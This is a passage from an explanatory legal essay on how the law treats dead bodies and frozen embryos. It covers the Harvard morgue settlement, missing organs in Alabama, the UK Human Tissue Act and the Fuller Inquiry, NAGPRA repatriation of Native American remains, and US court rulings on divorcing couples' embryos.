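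The judges then applied a test from an earlier organ donation case. Isolated mistakes do not defeat the immunity, even if they are negligent, but "peculiarly pervasive noncompliance" can. They found that the allegations met this test. The plaintiffs alleged that Lodge's conduct had gone on for years and involved many bodies, that there were few controls to stop him, and that he drove to work with the licence plate "Grim-R". A very similar scandal at the University of California, Los Angeles, in 2004 should have served as a warning. The court also let the claims proceed against Mark Cicchetti, the programme's managing director, who supervised Lodge and embalmed bodies in the morgue himself, but dismissed those against Tracey Fay, who handled administration and was rarely there.

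The judges enforced a duty that comes from the Act, and their opinion never mentions quasi-property. They did support the duty with an 1897 decision about a duty to the dead "imposed by the universal feelings of mankind", a phrase that also appears in *Pierce*. A similar donation law could probably have led to the same result in a state without a quasi-property doctrine.

Harvard settled before any trial, so no court has decided whether it acted in bad faith. Nate Raymond of Reuters reported that a judge gave preliminary approval to the $53 million settlement on 18 August 2026. According to Harvard Magazine's *Harvard Agrees to $53 Million Settlement in Body Parts Theft Case*, the medical school must also make a live statement to the families condemning Lodge's acts, summarise its improvements to the donation programme, and set up a scholarship in honour of donors.

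Relatives can claim under the settlement without proving that Lodge took their donor's remains. Harvard told families in 2023 that it might never know for certain whose remains he had taken. According to Levine (2026), in *Harvard $53M Morgue Settlement for Donor Families*, relatives can claim until 9 December 2026 if the donor's body left the morgue at any time between 2003 and March 2023. Some relatives may therefore receive money for a body that Lodge never touched, whereas the 11 September families lost partly because they could not show whose remains were in the debris.

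Donation programmes can no longer count on blanket immunity, as the families' lawyers say in Morgan & Morgan's *Proposed Settlement Agreement Reached for Harvard Morgue Case*, but this is true only for extreme cases. A school that loses one body through carelessness may still be immune in Massachusetts.

### Missing organs in Alabama

In 2018 medical students at the University of Alabama at Birmingham noticed that a suspiciously large share of their specimens came from people who had died in state prisons. The university carried out autopsies for the prison system, which provided 23% of its autopsy division's income between 2006 and 2015. A warden could limit an autopsy to finding the cause of death. According to one of the university's doctors, wardens always authorised autopsies without limits, and nobody asked the prisoners or their families. Burton takes these details from a lawsuit complaint,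 so they are allegations rather than findings.

The lawsuit concerned Brandon Dotson, who died in custody in 2023. His family paid for a second autopsy because they distrusted the prison system, and the pathologist found that his heart was missing. He was not an organ donor. The family sued in federal court for damages and the return of the heart. At a three-hour hearing, lawyers questioned five witnesses from the prison, the autopsy facility and the places in between, but nobody could say where the heart was. The parties jointly dismissed the case in April 2024, and a spokesman for the state's attorney general said the family had lacked evidence from the start. A month later, the university ended its agreement with the prisons.

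That same year a funeral director told the family of another prisoner, Jim Kennedy Jr., that all his internal organs were missing and only his eyes remained. His sister-in-law asked the university to return them. A supervisor told her that nobody had ever made such a request. When she asked who would bury a person without organs, the answer was "we do it all the time".

Alabama law was already unfavorable to these families before they looked for evidence. In 2018 the state's highest court held that medical examiners may keep an organ such as a brain without relatives' permission and without telling them. British law generally requires consent before anyone keeps organs for research.

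### Would full property rights help?

Burton thinks American courts should treat human remains as the property of the next of kin, and argues that English judges recognised such rights in practice, despite what Coke had written. In 1841 they ordered a jailer to hand over a dead prisoner's body, which he was keeping until the executors paid a debt. In *Herring v. Walround* (1682), a showman had embalmed conjoined twins and kept exhibiting them. The court ordered him to bury them and account to their mother for the money he had made.

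These cases show that English courts would protect a body, but not that anyone owned it. In the jailer's case, the judges ordered him to hand over the body so that the executors could bury it, which is all that quasi-property requires. In a 1788 case that Burton also cites, the judges punished a body snatcher for indecency, and Rogers reads the decision as upholding Coke's rule. Burton is more persuasive in arguing that American courts took over marriage from the English church courts without difficulty, so the absence of church courts was never a good reason to give relatives less than full rights.

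It is unclear what the Dotsons would have gained from a property claim. Burton says courts could replace vague judgments with the ordinary tests for damaged property, which measure the loss in value or the cost of repair. But a body has no lawful market price, with or without its heart, and nobody can repair it. Michigan judges made much the same point in 1899, when they refused to let someone use the ordinary claim for the return of goods to recover a corpse because a jury could not put a price on it. Property law also usually awards nothing for distress, which is why the owner of a dead dog generally recovers only what the dog was worth. A family that swapped its sepulchre claim for a property claim could therefore lose damages for distress, the only kind worth having.

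Property rights would help in other ways. If someone returns your car without its engine, you can still sue for the engine, so the parents in *Shipley* might have had a claim for the brain. Prosecutors could charge theft without the difficulties of the present rule. Relatives could demand the profits from misuse, as the twins' mother did in 1682, which would give institutions a reason to keep better records. Some of this is possible already. In 1991 a federal appeal court held that a relative's interest in a body deserved constitutional protection as property, without making the body ordinary property for every purpose.

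But none of this would have solved the Dotsons' immediate problem, which was that they could not prove who had taken the heart or where it had gone. States are also generally immune from damages claims in federal court, whatever the legal status of the thing they have lost. A duty to get consent and to record every organ kept would have helped the family more than ownership.

Burton could answer the worry about a trade in corpses, since ownership need not include every usual power, such as the power to sell. The article focuses on the powers to possess, manage and exclude. But relatives already have limited versions of these powers, so the remaining argument is mainly for better remedies, which legislatures could provide without classifying the dead as property.

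Full ownership could even harm some of the people Burton most wants to protect. Many prisoners' families cannot afford to claim the body, and ordinary property usually passes to the state when nobody claims it.

### The dead as quasi-persons

In *Dead Bodies as Quasi-Persons*, Ela Leshem (2024) compares the body of a man who dies alone with his old coat. Nobody minds if the city throws the coat away or gives it to someone who is cold, but the law does not regard his body in the same way. She argues that American law gives dead bodies a moral status between things and persons, above venerated objects and somewhere near living animals. On her account, dead bodies have few of the interests of a living person, but they do have an interest in dignity.

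Her evidence comes from criminal statutes, tort law (the law of civil wrongs), licensing systems and zoning ordinances across the fifty states and five territories. Many of these rules separate human bodies from things of lower status, such as waste and animal carcasses. Others require people to treat the dead as named individuals, or forbid exposing, mutilating or sexually abusing them. Leshem regards quasi-property as another aspect of the same status, since relatives hold their limited rights in order to care for the body. She suggests that further research could extend the approach to animals, fetuses, plants and AI models.

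One could object that these rules all protect the living, either grieving relatives or a public disgusted by the abuse of corpses. Offences against corpses do not depend on whether the dead person had a family, which counts against the claim that only relatives' feelings matter. It is harder to rule out that the rules protect public decency, because a law against indecency and a law protecting the dignity of the dead would forbid most of the same acts. Leshem also allows for a more modest reading, in which the interests belong to the person who died and the law merely treats the body as if it had them. Her description of the law could therefore be correct even if a corpse has no interests.

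Unclaimed bodies are the hardest test of quasi-property status. Jock Adams, a Black man who had spent two decades in homeless shelters, jails and prisons, died of an overdose in Washington, D.C., in 2018. His brother could not afford a burial. The city paid $485 for a cremation, placed the ashes in a well-known cemetery and held a memorial service for him and other unclaimed residents. A few years earlier, the city would have sent him to a pet crematory and then to an overgrown plot in Baltimore. If he had died five miles farther north, in Maryland, the state would probably have given his body to a medical school or research institute under an 1882 law that was still in force when Leshem wrote. Maryland charges institutions about $140 for a body and $84 for a torso or head, and they can use the remains for research that includes testing military weapons.

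Leshem presents this as mistreatment that violates the law's own commitment to dignity. It can also be read as evidence against her view, because a legal system that gave dead bodies an interest in dignity would not remove so much of their protection when nobody claims them.

An unclaimed body has no relative to bring a sepulchre claim, so its protection depends on prosecutors and on the same public authorities that dispose of it. Calling the body a quasi-person does not give anyone else the right to sue. Quasi-personhood would give judges a better reason to object to what happened to Brandon Dotson, whose body was returned without its heart. The wrong would be what someone did to his body, and returning the rest of it would not correct that. But his family would still have needed a rule against keeping the heart and a way to find out who had it.

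Legislatures can change the rules for using corpses without settling what a corpse is in law. In 2016 New York changed its practice of making unclaimed bodies available to medical schools, but corpses there remained quasi-property.

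## Laws requiring consent, licences and the return of human remains

Two statutes regulate the treatment of human remains in detail without defining the legal status of a corpse. Britain's Human Tissue Act 2004 requires consent and licences for keeping and using dead bodies and their parts. The US Native American Graves Protection and Repatriation Act 1990 (NAGPRA) requires museums and federal agencies to list the Native American remains they hold and return them to descendants and tribes. Any effect these statutes have had must therefore come from their rules or from the people who used them.

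### The organs at Alder Hey

In September 1999 a witness at an inquiry into children's heart surgery in Bristol mentioned a large collection of hearts at Alder Hey, a children's hospital in Liverpool. A second inquiry, led by the barrister Michael Redfern, reported in January 2001 that Dick van Velzen, the hospital's pathologist from 1988 to 1995, had ordered staff to keep the organs from every post-mortem examination. More than 2,000 containers held parts of about 850 infants, and nobody had done much with most of them. Parents learned that they had buried only part of their children's bodies, and some held a second or third funeral as the hospital found more remains. A national census then counted more than 100,000 organs, body parts, stillborn babies and fetuses in English hospitals and medical schools.

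The law in force at the time, the Human Tissue Act 1961, did not clearly require anyone's consent. A hospital could keep organs if it had made reasonable enquiries and had no reason to believe that relatives objected. The Act set no penalty for a hospital that failed to ask.

Civil law offered the parents little either. English relatives had no equivalent of the American quasi-property right, and in 2004 a High Court judge hearing test cases from other hospitals refused to recognise a claim for wrongful interference with a body. Parents could sue for psychiatric injury caused by negligence, but only one of the three test claimants won.

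### What the 2004 Act requires

The new Act came into force in England, Wales and Northern Ireland in September 2006, while Scotland passed its own law. Under the Act, people generally need "appropriate consent" to store or use a body or its parts for listed purposes, which include research, teaching, transplantation and public display. The dead person's own decision comes first. If they made none and appointed nobody to decide for them, the choice passes to the person ranked highest on a list that runs from spouses and partners to longstanding friends.

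Relatives can consent to some uses of a body, but not to public display or dissection by medical students. For those, the person must have consented while alive, in writing and before a witness. Legislators have since relaxed the rule for organ transplants, and most adults now count as willing donors unless they opted out. A coroner can still order a post-mortem without consent to establish why someone died, but a hospital that wants to use the tissue for research afterwards needs consent.

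Anyone who breaks the consent rule can go to prison for up to three years, unless they reasonably believed they had consent. The same maximum applies to anyone who carries out an activity that requires a licence without having one. These rules don't cover sperm, eggs and embryos, because Britain's fertility regulator oversees them.

The Act also created a regulator, the Human Tissue Authority (HTA), which licenses medical schools, tissue banks, mortuaries that carry out post-mortems, and some museums. Each licence names an individual responsible for compliance. Licence holders pay fees that help fund the HTA, which can add conditions to a licence or revoke it.

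### Inspections and incidents

The Human Tissue Authority raised its inspection target by 50% in 2022/23 and again, to 222, for 2023/24. It carried out 226 inspections that year, according to its *2023/24 Annual Report and Accounts*. In 2024/25 its inspectors found an average of four shortfalls per visit, and 6.4 in the post-mortem sector, according to its *2024/25 review* (2025). The higher average for mortuaries may mean that they are worse run than tissue banks, or that inspectors now examine them more closely, as the regulator had introduced unannounced inspections there.

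Prosecutions under the Act have been rare, so the system relies heavily on inspection and on hospitals' own reports. Mortuaries must tell the regulator about serious incidents, such as accidental damage to a body or keeping organs against a family's wishes. In March 2026 inspectors visited Nottingham University Hospitals and found a "serious and long-running failure" to report incidents. They also found eight bodies in a state of advanced deterioration. In its account of the visit, the charity Patient Safety Learning also mentions revelations about the treatment of newborn babies' bodies and the arrest of two men.

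The regulator then made every licensed mortuary check its incident records from April 2015 to June 2026 and declare on a form whether it had reported everything. This check could only find incidents that someone had recorded at the time. Mortuaries had until 18 September to return the form and until 30 September to submit any missing reports. Under the Human Tissue Authority's *Sector-wide compliance assessment for Post Mortem establishments* (2026), the health secretary would receive the names of any that did not respond.

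### What the Fuller Inquiry found

David Fuller, a maintenance worker, sexually abused the bodies of at least 101 women and girls in hospital mortuaries in Kent. The victims were aged 9 to 100, and the offences took place between 2005 and 2020, according to the Fuller Inquiry (2025). The HTA licensed the mortuaries for most of that period. Police caught him only after new evidence linked him to two murders in 1987. He was convicted of the mortuary offences under the Sexual Offences Act 2003.

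The government set up the Fuller Inquiry under Sir Jonathan Michael. It examined first the hospital trust and then all the other places where the dead are kept. Its *Phase 2 report* (2025) made 75 recommendations. The main one was that statutory regulation should protect the security and dignity of the dead in every setting.

The report traced part of the problem to the Act's definitions. Newswav's *Government urged to introduce 'statutory' regulations* explains that the regulator's remit covers "material that has come from a human body" rather than the body itself. Several other organisations also have some responsibility for mortuaries, but none has the security and dignity of the dead as its main objective. The definition makes sense as a response to the Alder Hey scandal, which was about organs in jars, but it suits a crime against a whole body much less well. A funeral director who stores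 a body until the burial needs no licence.

The Department of Health and Social Care's *Interim update on government progress in responding to the Fuller Inquiry* reported that ministers had accepted 11 recommendations in full and were still considering 21. On 15 July 2026, ministers told Parliament that they had accepted most of the 75 recommendations in full, but were still considering how funeral regulation would affect businesses and local councils (Hansard's *Written Statements* (2026)). They promised a full response after the contest for a new prime minister.

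Sixteen days later, on 31 July, a judge sentenced Robert Bush, a funeral director in Hull, to 20 years in prison on 67 charges, including preventing lawful burials, fraud and theft. The same day, in the Department of Health and Social Care's *Government takes action to crack down on rogue funeral operators* (2026), ministers announced that they would develop proposals to regulate the funeral sector. Both trade associations quoted in the announcement supported the work. One of them already inspects its members' premises, but a firm can avoid those inspections by not joining.

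Ministers asked the Law Commission, the official adviser on law reform, to review the criminal law on the dead. The review may cover dismemberment and killers who refuse to reveal where a body is, according to Carolino (2026), in *UK Law Commission to study offences against dead bodies, human remains*.

### Skulls for sale

Selling a human skull is generally legal in Britain. Orie reported for CNN that the Act prohibits trade in body parts only when they are meant for transplantation. The Act's consent rules also don't cover people who died more than a century ago, which excludes most of the ancestral remains that collectors took from Africa and elsewhere under colonial rule, according to the Otago Daily Times' *Calls to repatriate foreign remains, artefacts from UK*.

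An MP speaking in the Commons for a bill to ban the trade described sales of a child's shrunken head and of skulls with hair and soft tissue still attached (Parallel Parliament, *Human Remains (Prohibition of Sale, Purchase and Advertising)*). In a March 2025 report, a cross-party group on reparations also called for a ban, and for the Act to cover all human remains, whatever their age (Museums Association, *Museums should stop displaying African ancestral remains, says report*, 2025). *To sell or not to sell* (Squires, Birch and colleagues, 2025) sets out the position of the British Association for Biological Anthropology and Osteoarchaeology on the trade.

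In December 2025 the government said that businesses must decide for themselves whether to prohibit such sales, taking account of the Act and their professional standards. Ministers from two departments had met to discuss the options (Parallel Parliament's *Human Remains* (2025)). A motion in the UK Parliament called for time to debate the bill.

The cross-party group wants to make selling human remains illegal because they are "not commercial objects but human beings". This wording is close to a status clause, and campaigners are using it to argue for a specific rule. A ban on sales would have the same legal effect without the phrase, though MPs might be less inclined to vote for it.

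The Act gave the British Museum and eight other national museums the power to return remains of people who died less than a thousand years before the provision took effect, if their trustees think it appropriate. The British Museum returned two bundles of cremated ashes to Aboriginal Tasmanians, but in 2008 it refused to return seven preserved Māori heads. In September 2026 the government began reviewing its guidance to museums on human remains, and the arts minister said the legal, ethical and moral debate had "evolved significantly", according to the Museums Association's *Government launches review of human remains guidance for museums* (2026).

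### NAGPRA and the right to claim

American law requires museums to return remains that a British museum may choose to keep. The law arose partly from a case in Iowa in 1971, when road builders disturbed a cemetery. The authorities promptly reburied 26 white settlers but sent the bones of a Native American woman and her baby to a laboratory. Maria Pearson, a Yankton Sioux woman, protested to the governor, and in 1976 Iowa passed a law to protect Native graves. Congress passed the federal law in 1990, after years of campaigning by tribes.

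NAGPRA recognises the rights of lineal descendants, Indian tribes and Native Hawaiian organisations (National NAGPRA Program's *NAGPRA in Fiscal Year 2023* (2024)). They can claim human remains, objects from graves, sacred objects and certain objects that belong to a whole community. The Act binds federal agencies and any museum or university that receives federal money. A separate law covers the Smithsonian Institution.

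Each institution had to draw up an inventory of its Native American remains, consult the tribes and work out which remains were connected to which tribes. If it found a connection, or if a tribe proved one, the institution had to return the remains on request. The legal term for this is repatriation, which means the institution gives up possession or control. According to National Park Service slides (2025), handing over physical custody alone is not enough, and a tribe need not answer questions about what it will do with the remains.

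Any person, not only the claimant, can send the federal programme a written allegation that an institution has failed to comply. Any person who alleges a violation can also sue in federal court, which can order a return. The Secretary of the Interior can fine museums, but not federal agencies. The basic fine is only a few thousand dollars per failure, a small sum for a university, with more for each day that a museum fails to comply after a final decision.

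Local tribes' claim to the man they called the Ancient One depended on proving that he was connected to living people. In 1996 two students found his skeleton, about 8,500 years old, beside the Columbia River in Washington State. The tribes claimed him, and scientists sued for permission to study him. A federal appeal court sided with the scientists in 2004 because it saw no evidence linking remains that old to any living people. DNA tests in 2015 showed that he was related to modern Native Americans. Congress ordered his return the following year, and the tribes buried him in 2017.

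Museums could more easily keep remains by classifying them as "culturally unidentifiable". The Act required museums to inventory these remains, but no regulation required museums to offer them to tribes until 2010, and the regulation adopted that year kept the category. Because of this classification, museums kept the remains of tens of thousands of people.

### The rules of January 2024

The Interior Department's replacement regulations took effect on 12 January 2024. They abolish the "unidentifiable" category and require institutions to defer to the traditional knowledge of tribes and descendants. Information about where a body came from can now be enough to establish a connection.

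It also creates a duty of care that applies while an institution still has the remains. Staff must consult the claimants about storage and handling, and make a good-faith effort to do what they ask. They must obtain "free, prior and informed consent" before exhibiting the remains, allowing access to them or doing research on them. The duty also covers the cultural items. Within weeks, it led the American Museum of Natural History in New York to close two halls of Native American exhibits and the Field Museum in Chicago to cover some of its display cases.

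The third change is a new timetable. Institutions must consult tribes and update their inventories by 10 January 2029, according to McKeown (2025), an anthropologist who used to work on the programme for the federal government. A public notice must follow within six months of the update, so that claimants know what they can ask for. The original deadline was 16 November 1995, but museums could apply for extensions, the last of which ended in 2000.

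### How many remains have gone back

The National Park Service publishes a table of the individuals who have not yet completed the process. The count is a minimum, because a box of mixed bones may hold more people than anyone can distinguish. The news organisation ProPublica (2025) keeps a database of the returns, updated to 6 January 2025.

| | Native American individuals |
|---|---|
| Returned in 2023 | 18,000, a record |
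| Returned in 2024 | More than 10,300, the third-highest total |
| Returned since 1990 | Nearly 60% of those reported |
| Still to be returned in January 2025 | At least 90,000 |

The 2024 figure comes from *Native remains repatriated* (Buffalo's Fire, 2025), which summarises the same data. An opinion column in the Albuquerque Journal gives nearly 130,000 returned out of 217,000 reported, which would leave about 87,000 not yet returned.

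The number of returns fell by more than 40% in the first year of the new rules. Shannon O'Loughlin, the head of the Association on American Indian Affairs, told ProPublica that the progress "shows the regulations are working". The annual totals cannot show this on their own, because the record year came before the rules took effect. Institutions may have been preparing for the rules, since the department had published a draft in October 2022. But ProPublica began a series in January 2023 naming the universities and museums with the largest collections, so the surge could equally be a response to bad publicity.

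A single institution can also greatly change a year's total. The Interior Department, which wrote the rules, and the Illinois State Museum accounted for much of the progress in 2024. California State University, Sacramento, returned the remains of 873 people.

At the 2024 pace, the remaining 90,000 returns would take almost nine years from January 2025. Even at the record pace, they would take five years, ending a year after the new deadline. That would not by itself break the rule, because the deadline applies only to inventories.

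### Why the inspections and returns happened

| | Human Tissue Act 2004 | NAGPRA |
|---|---|---|
| Who has the duty | Anyone who stores or uses human tissue for a listed purpose | Federal agencies, and museums and universities with federal money |
| Main duty | Get consent and, for many activities, a licence | List remains, consult and return |
| Who usually starts enforcement | The regulator | A tribe or descendant |
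| Possible sanctions | Licence conditions, loss of the licence, prison | Court orders, and civil penalties for museums |
| Main gaps | Funeral directors, and people who died over a century ago | Remains in private hands |

The British inspections depend on having an agency to carry them out, and before 2006 no public body had the job of visiting mortuaries. The contrast with funeral directors supports this explanation, because they work in the same country with the same public attitudes to the dead, and the state does not inspect them in this way. But inspections may still miss the worst problems. Fuller committed most of his crimes in licensed mortuaries, and Nottingham failed to report incidents for years.

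The work of an agency explains much less about the American returns. The federal programme receives inventories, publishes notices and looks into allegations, as it had for decades before the record year. Its staff do not inspect museum storerooms the way British inspectors inspect mortuaries.

Institutions seem to have compiled their inventories because they had deadlines. McKeown points out that they had to complete them between 1990 and 1995 and must now update them, even if nobody has asked for anything back. The inventories matter because a tribe cannot claim ancestors it does not know a museum has. The first deadline produced lists, but institutions kept many of the remains, which they listed as "unidentifiable". The British regulator used a similar method in 2026, setting a deadline and threatening to give ministers the names of those who did not reply.

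Returns also need an organised claimant. American tribes have governments, lawyers and often a historic preservation officer, and these officers have a national association. An individual family in London or Hull has none of this. The communities that ask British museums for their ancestors' remains can be just as well organised, but the British Museum could refuse to return the Māori heads because its trustees had the power to return them and no duty to do so. Organised claimants and a duty to return together best explain the American totals. This also fits what happened to the "unidentifiable" remains, for which the duty was weak or missing.

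Public scandal is the most obvious explanation in Britain. Alder Hey led to the Act, and the big increase in inspections came soon after Fuller's conviction in late 2021. The records check followed Nottingham, and the plan to regulate funerals followed Hull. But each reform tends to cover only the problem that the scandal exposed. Parliament regulated tissue after a scandal about organs, and took no step towards licensing funeral directors until a funeral director was imprisoned. The Fuller Inquiry tried to avoid this pattern by proposing to regulate every setting at once, but a year later ministers were still considering the funeral part of the proposal.

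NAGPRA had its own scandals, but its results have also depended on constant pressure. In June 2026 Senator Brian Schatz of Hawaii, vice chair of the Senate Committee on Indian Affairs, again urged 15 museums and universities to return the Native ancestral remains they hold (Maui Now, *Schatz presses Museums and Universities to quickly return Native ancestral remains*, 2026). According to the Albuquerque column, future compliance is under threat. Compliance depends on an office run by the National Park Service. If that office cannot process the inventories due by January 2029, tribes will have to rely more on the courts, where they must pay their own lawyers.

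## Frozen embryos and "special respect" in American courts

American museums have had federal rules on human remains since 1990, but American fertility clinics have very few federal rules. In vitro fertilisation (IVF) joins eggs and sperm in a laboratory. It often produces more embryos than a woman can use at once, so clinics freeze the rest, which may survive for decades. A federal Ethics Advisory Board debated regulation after the first IVF birth in 1978, but the government then did nothing (Will, 2026, *Embryonic Children, Double Effects, and the Regulation of Reproductive Technologies*), while Britain licenses its clinics. American couples who disagreed about their embryos had to ask a judge to decide, usually during or after a divorce, and most judges had no legislation to guide them.

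### The Davises' quarrel

*Davis v. Davis*, a Tennessee case about seven frozen embryos, became the model for many later rulings. Mary Sue Davis had had five tubal pregnancies and could not conceive naturally. She and her husband Junior made six attempts at IVF, which cost $35,000 and never produced a pregnancy. In December 1988 a doctor retrieved nine eggs, and the Knoxville clinic froze seven of the resulting embryos. The couple never signed the usual consent forms because the clinic was moving and nobody could find them in time. Two months later Junior filed for divorce. He had doubted the marriage for a year or more and had hoped that a baby would save it.

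By the time the case reached the Tennessee Supreme Court, Mary Sue and Junior had both remarried. Mary Sue no longer wanted to use the embryos herself, but she wanted to give them to a childless couple. Junior wanted the clinic to discard them.

The judges took their three classifications from a 1990 ethics report by the American Fertility Society, a medical association. On one view, an embryo has the rights of a person from fertilisation, so it must have the chance to implant in a womb. On the opposite view, it is like any other human tissue, and whoever has authority over it may do anything with it. The society reported that most people held a view between these. On this view, an embryo deserves more respect than tissue because it could become a person and has symbolic meaning for many people, but less than a person because it may never develop that far.

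The judges adopted the middle view and its phrase, "special respect". However, the society had explained the phrase mainly as a duty not to injure children who might be born after a transfer. That duty is a good reason to handle embryos carefully if they are going to be implanted, but it gives a court little help in deciding whether anyone should implant them.

The judges devised a separate test for disputes between former partners. A court should first ask what both partners now want. If they disagree, any earlier agreement between them should bind them. If they made none, the court weighs their interests, and the partner who does not want a child should ordinarily win if the other has a reasonable chance of becoming a parent another way. A partner with no such chance has a stronger case, but one who only wants to donate the embryos will lose. The judges said the test did not give the partner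 who objects an automatic veto.

The Davises had made no agreement about the embryos, so the judges weighed their interests. Junior had grown up in a home for boys after his parents divorced, and had seen his father only three more times. He did not want a child of his to live apart from either parent, and said he would fight for custody if another couple had a child from the embryos. If he won, Mary Sue would have to accept that her treatment had been futile, which the judges thought a real but lighter burden. They called the state's interest in the embryos "at best slight", since Tennessee's abortion law let a woman end a pregnancy in the first three months. The embryos' potential for life therefore counted for almost nothing in the decision, and the clinic was free to deal with them in its usual way.

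### Agreement, consent and balance

In the Fairfax County Circuit Court's *Honeyhline Heidemann v. Jason Heidemann* (2025), a Virginia judge sorted the rulings since then into three approaches.

Courts that follow the contractual approach enforce the agreement the couple signed. Maureen and Steven Kass had agreed that their IVF programme could use any leftover embryos for research if they could not decide what to do with them. When they divorced, she wanted to use the remaining five to have a child. In 1998 New York's highest court enforced the agreement and found no need to decide whether embryos deserve special respect.

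A few courts allow embryos to be used only if both partners agree at the time. In *Witten* (2003), the Iowa Supreme Court held that either partner could change their mind about an earlier agreement until someone used or destroyed the embryos. If the partners cannot agree, the embryos stay frozen, and whoever opposes destroying them pays the storage fees. This seemingly neutral rule favours the partner who does not want a child, because an embryo cannot develop into one while it is frozen.

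The third approach is the balancing that Tennessee used when there was no agreement. Colorado's Supreme Court adopted it in *Rooks* (2018), a case about a couple with three children and six frozen embryos. The lower courts had sided with the husband, who wanted no more children. The Supreme Court sent the case back because they had considered factors they should not have. For example, a judge may not consider whether the wife can afford another child, or suggest that she adopt. The Tennessee judges had suggested adoption, pointing out that Mary Sue had once tried to adopt.

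Virginia's Court of Appeals adopted a similar list of factors in *Jessee v. Jessee* (2021). It includes the couple's original reasons for IVF, whether the person who wants the embryos could have biological children another way, the burden on the person who does not want to become a parent, and any sign that someone is using the embryos as leverage in the divorce. The trial judge had given the couple's single embryo to the wife and refused to compensate the husband for his share because the embryo had no market value, according to the published opinion.

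The courts have also disagreed about classification. Appeal courts in Maryland (2023) and Indiana (2024) repeated the Tennessee view that embryos are neither persons nor property. But in *McQueen v. Gadberry* (2016), a Missouri appeal court held that embryos are marital property "of a special character", and said that as such they deserve special respect. The wife had argued that they were children, relying on a 1980s Missouri statute that declares that life begins at conception and, as Will explains, requires courts to give the unborn the rights of other persons as far as the federal constitution allows. The judges thought applying it would violate her former husband's right not to have children. They gave the embryos to both jointly, so that neither could use them without the other's written consent.

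### Texas and Virginia

The McQueen ruling and *Davis* both drew on *Roe v. Wade*, the 1973 decision that protected abortion throughout the United States. The US Supreme Court overturned *Roe* in *Dobbs* in 2022, and Caroline Antoun of Denton, Texas, soon tried to use the change in her divorce. She and her husband Gaby had agreed before IVF that he would get any remaining embryos if they divorced. *How a Denton divorce could imperil IVF access in Texas* (The Texas Tribune, 2024) reported that Texas courts enforced the agreement, relying on earlier rulings that embryos are quasi-property, which a contract can govern. This kind of quasi-property has little beyond its name in common with relatives' limited rights over a corpse, because Gaby got the power to decide whether anyone would use the embryos.

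Caroline replied that Texas abortion law defines an unborn child as a person, so a court should treat the dispute as a custody case (KERA News' *Texas Supreme Court won't review Denton IVF case* (2024)). The appeal judges said in 2023 that *Dobbs* had not determined the rights of embryos stored outside the body. Kerr (2023), in a concurring opinion in *Caroline Michelle Antoun v. Gaby Elias Antoun*, noted that another Texas court had expected 17 years earlier that the legislature would settle the question. The Texas Supreme Court refused to hear the case in June 2024 without giving reasons. Caroline's lawyers said they were considering the US Supreme Court (The Texas Tribune's *Texas Supreme Court rejects case that could have imperiled IVF access* (2024)).

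In the Virginia case, Honeyhline and Jason Heidemann had one child from IVF and two frozen embryos when they separated in 2017. Their divorce settlement listed the embryos under "Division of Personal Property" but left them in storage until the couple agreed or a court decided what to do with them. In 2019 she asked to use them and he refused. The divorce court dismissed her request, so she sued for partition, the procedure for dividing or selling things that people own jointly.

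Virginia's partition statute covers "goods or chattels". In February 2023 Judge Richard Gardiner ruled that embryos could be chattels, partly because an earlier version of the law had allowed courts to divide slaves among their owners. Barakat (2023), in *Judge's use of slavery law to rule that frozen embryos are 'chattel'*, reported the outrage that followed. Another judge, Dontae Bugg, took over the case and rejected this reasoning in March 2025. He thought that legislators had removed the reference to slaves because it was a disgrace, and that its removal counted against dividing human beings or the embryos they create.

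His practical objections were at least as strong. The statute requires a valuation by a licensed real estate appraiser, and such appraisers do not value embryos. Honeyhline proposed valuing them at the cost of creating and storing them, but each cycle of treatment produces a different number of embryos, and the clinic had graded these two differently. Jason testified that each was priceless. A fertility doctor told the court that most of the profession considers selling embryos unethical, and Bugg found no case anywhere in which a court had ordered a sale. He dismissed the suit and left the problem to Virginia's legislature.

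Honeyhline's lawyer planned to appeal, according to the Progress Educational Trust, a British charity that follows fertility law. Honeyhline had survived cancer, so she might have done well under a balancing test, in which courts consider whether a person has other ways of having children. No court applied one to her case, because Bugg thought the test belonged in divorce proceedings and Honeyhline had raised the question only after her divorce.

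### What the label decided

The table sets each court's classification beside the rule that settled the case.

| Case | Classification | What settled it | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Davis* (Tennessee) | Neither persons nor property, but owed special respect | Balance of interests | No donation |
| *Kass* (New York) | Special respect left undecided | Written agreement | Research |
| *Witten* (Iowa) | Not children under custody law | Both must consent | Storage |
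| *McQueen* (Missouri) | Marital property of a special character | Both must consent | Storage |
| *Rooks* (Colorado) | A special kind of marital property | Balance of interests | New hearing |
| *Antoun* (Texas) | Quasi-property | Written agreement | Embryos to the husband |
| *Heidemann* (Virginia, 2025) | Not goods or chattels | No workable way to value or sell them | Suit dismissed |

In each of these disputes, the court asked what the former partners had wanted or agreed, or whether the law gave it any power to intervene. Special respect did not decide any of them. Iowa and Missouri reached the same result, although only Missouri called the embryos property, and Tennessee and Colorado weighed interests in much the same way under different labels.

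The refusal to treat embryos as children did matter, because it left the decision with the couple. Ordinary property status would also do that, and it sometimes gives the couple more rights. In 1989 a federal judge in Virginia let the Yorks sue an institute that refused to send their frozen embryo to a clinic in California. The judge treated their agreement as a bailment, like leaving a coat at a cloakroom, so the institute had a duty to return the embryo.

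The best case for special respect concerns sales. Bugg's conclusion that a court should not auction an embryo fits the Tennessee view better than the view that embryos are simply property. But he also wrote that the statute would not allow partition regardless of the embryos' status, so even here the result did not depend on the label.

### When a clinic loses embryos

Couples whose embryos are destroyed by a clinic's mistake usually want compensation, and here too the result has depended on other rules. In an early case of deliberate destruction, a woman called Del Zio won $50,000 for emotional distress in 1978 after a New York doctor destroyed the dish in which her egg was being fertilised.

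The largest public award came after a storage tank failed at the Pacific Fertility Center in San Francisco on 4 March 2018, ruining about 3,500 eggs and embryos. In June 2021 a federal jury awarded $14.975 million to three women who had lost eggs and a married couple who had lost embryos. More than $14 million of it was for pain, suffering and emotional distress (Insurance Journal, 2021). The jury put 90% of the blame on Chart, the tank's manufacturer, and 10% on the clinic. It found that a manufacturing defect was the main cause and that Chart had negligently failed to recall a faulty controller that monitored the liquid nitrogen (Courthouse News).

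Chart and the clinic appealed. The parties settled days before the hearing, and Chart set aside more than $300 million for other patients' lawsuits, according to Fertility Bridge's *Chart Inc reserves >$300 million to settle suits*. Chart also sued a supplier to recover part of the cost but dropped that claim in March 2025 (Woolston 2025, *Freezer Co. Drops Supplier Suit Over $15M Embryo Loss*).

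The women who had lost eggs recovered under the same verdict as the couple who had lost embryos, although nobody claims that an unfertilised egg, which cannot develop into a child by itself, deserves special respect in the Tennessee sense. The jury applied the ordinary law on defective products and compensated people for losing a chance to have children. American pet owners, by contrast, generally receive no compensation for grief.

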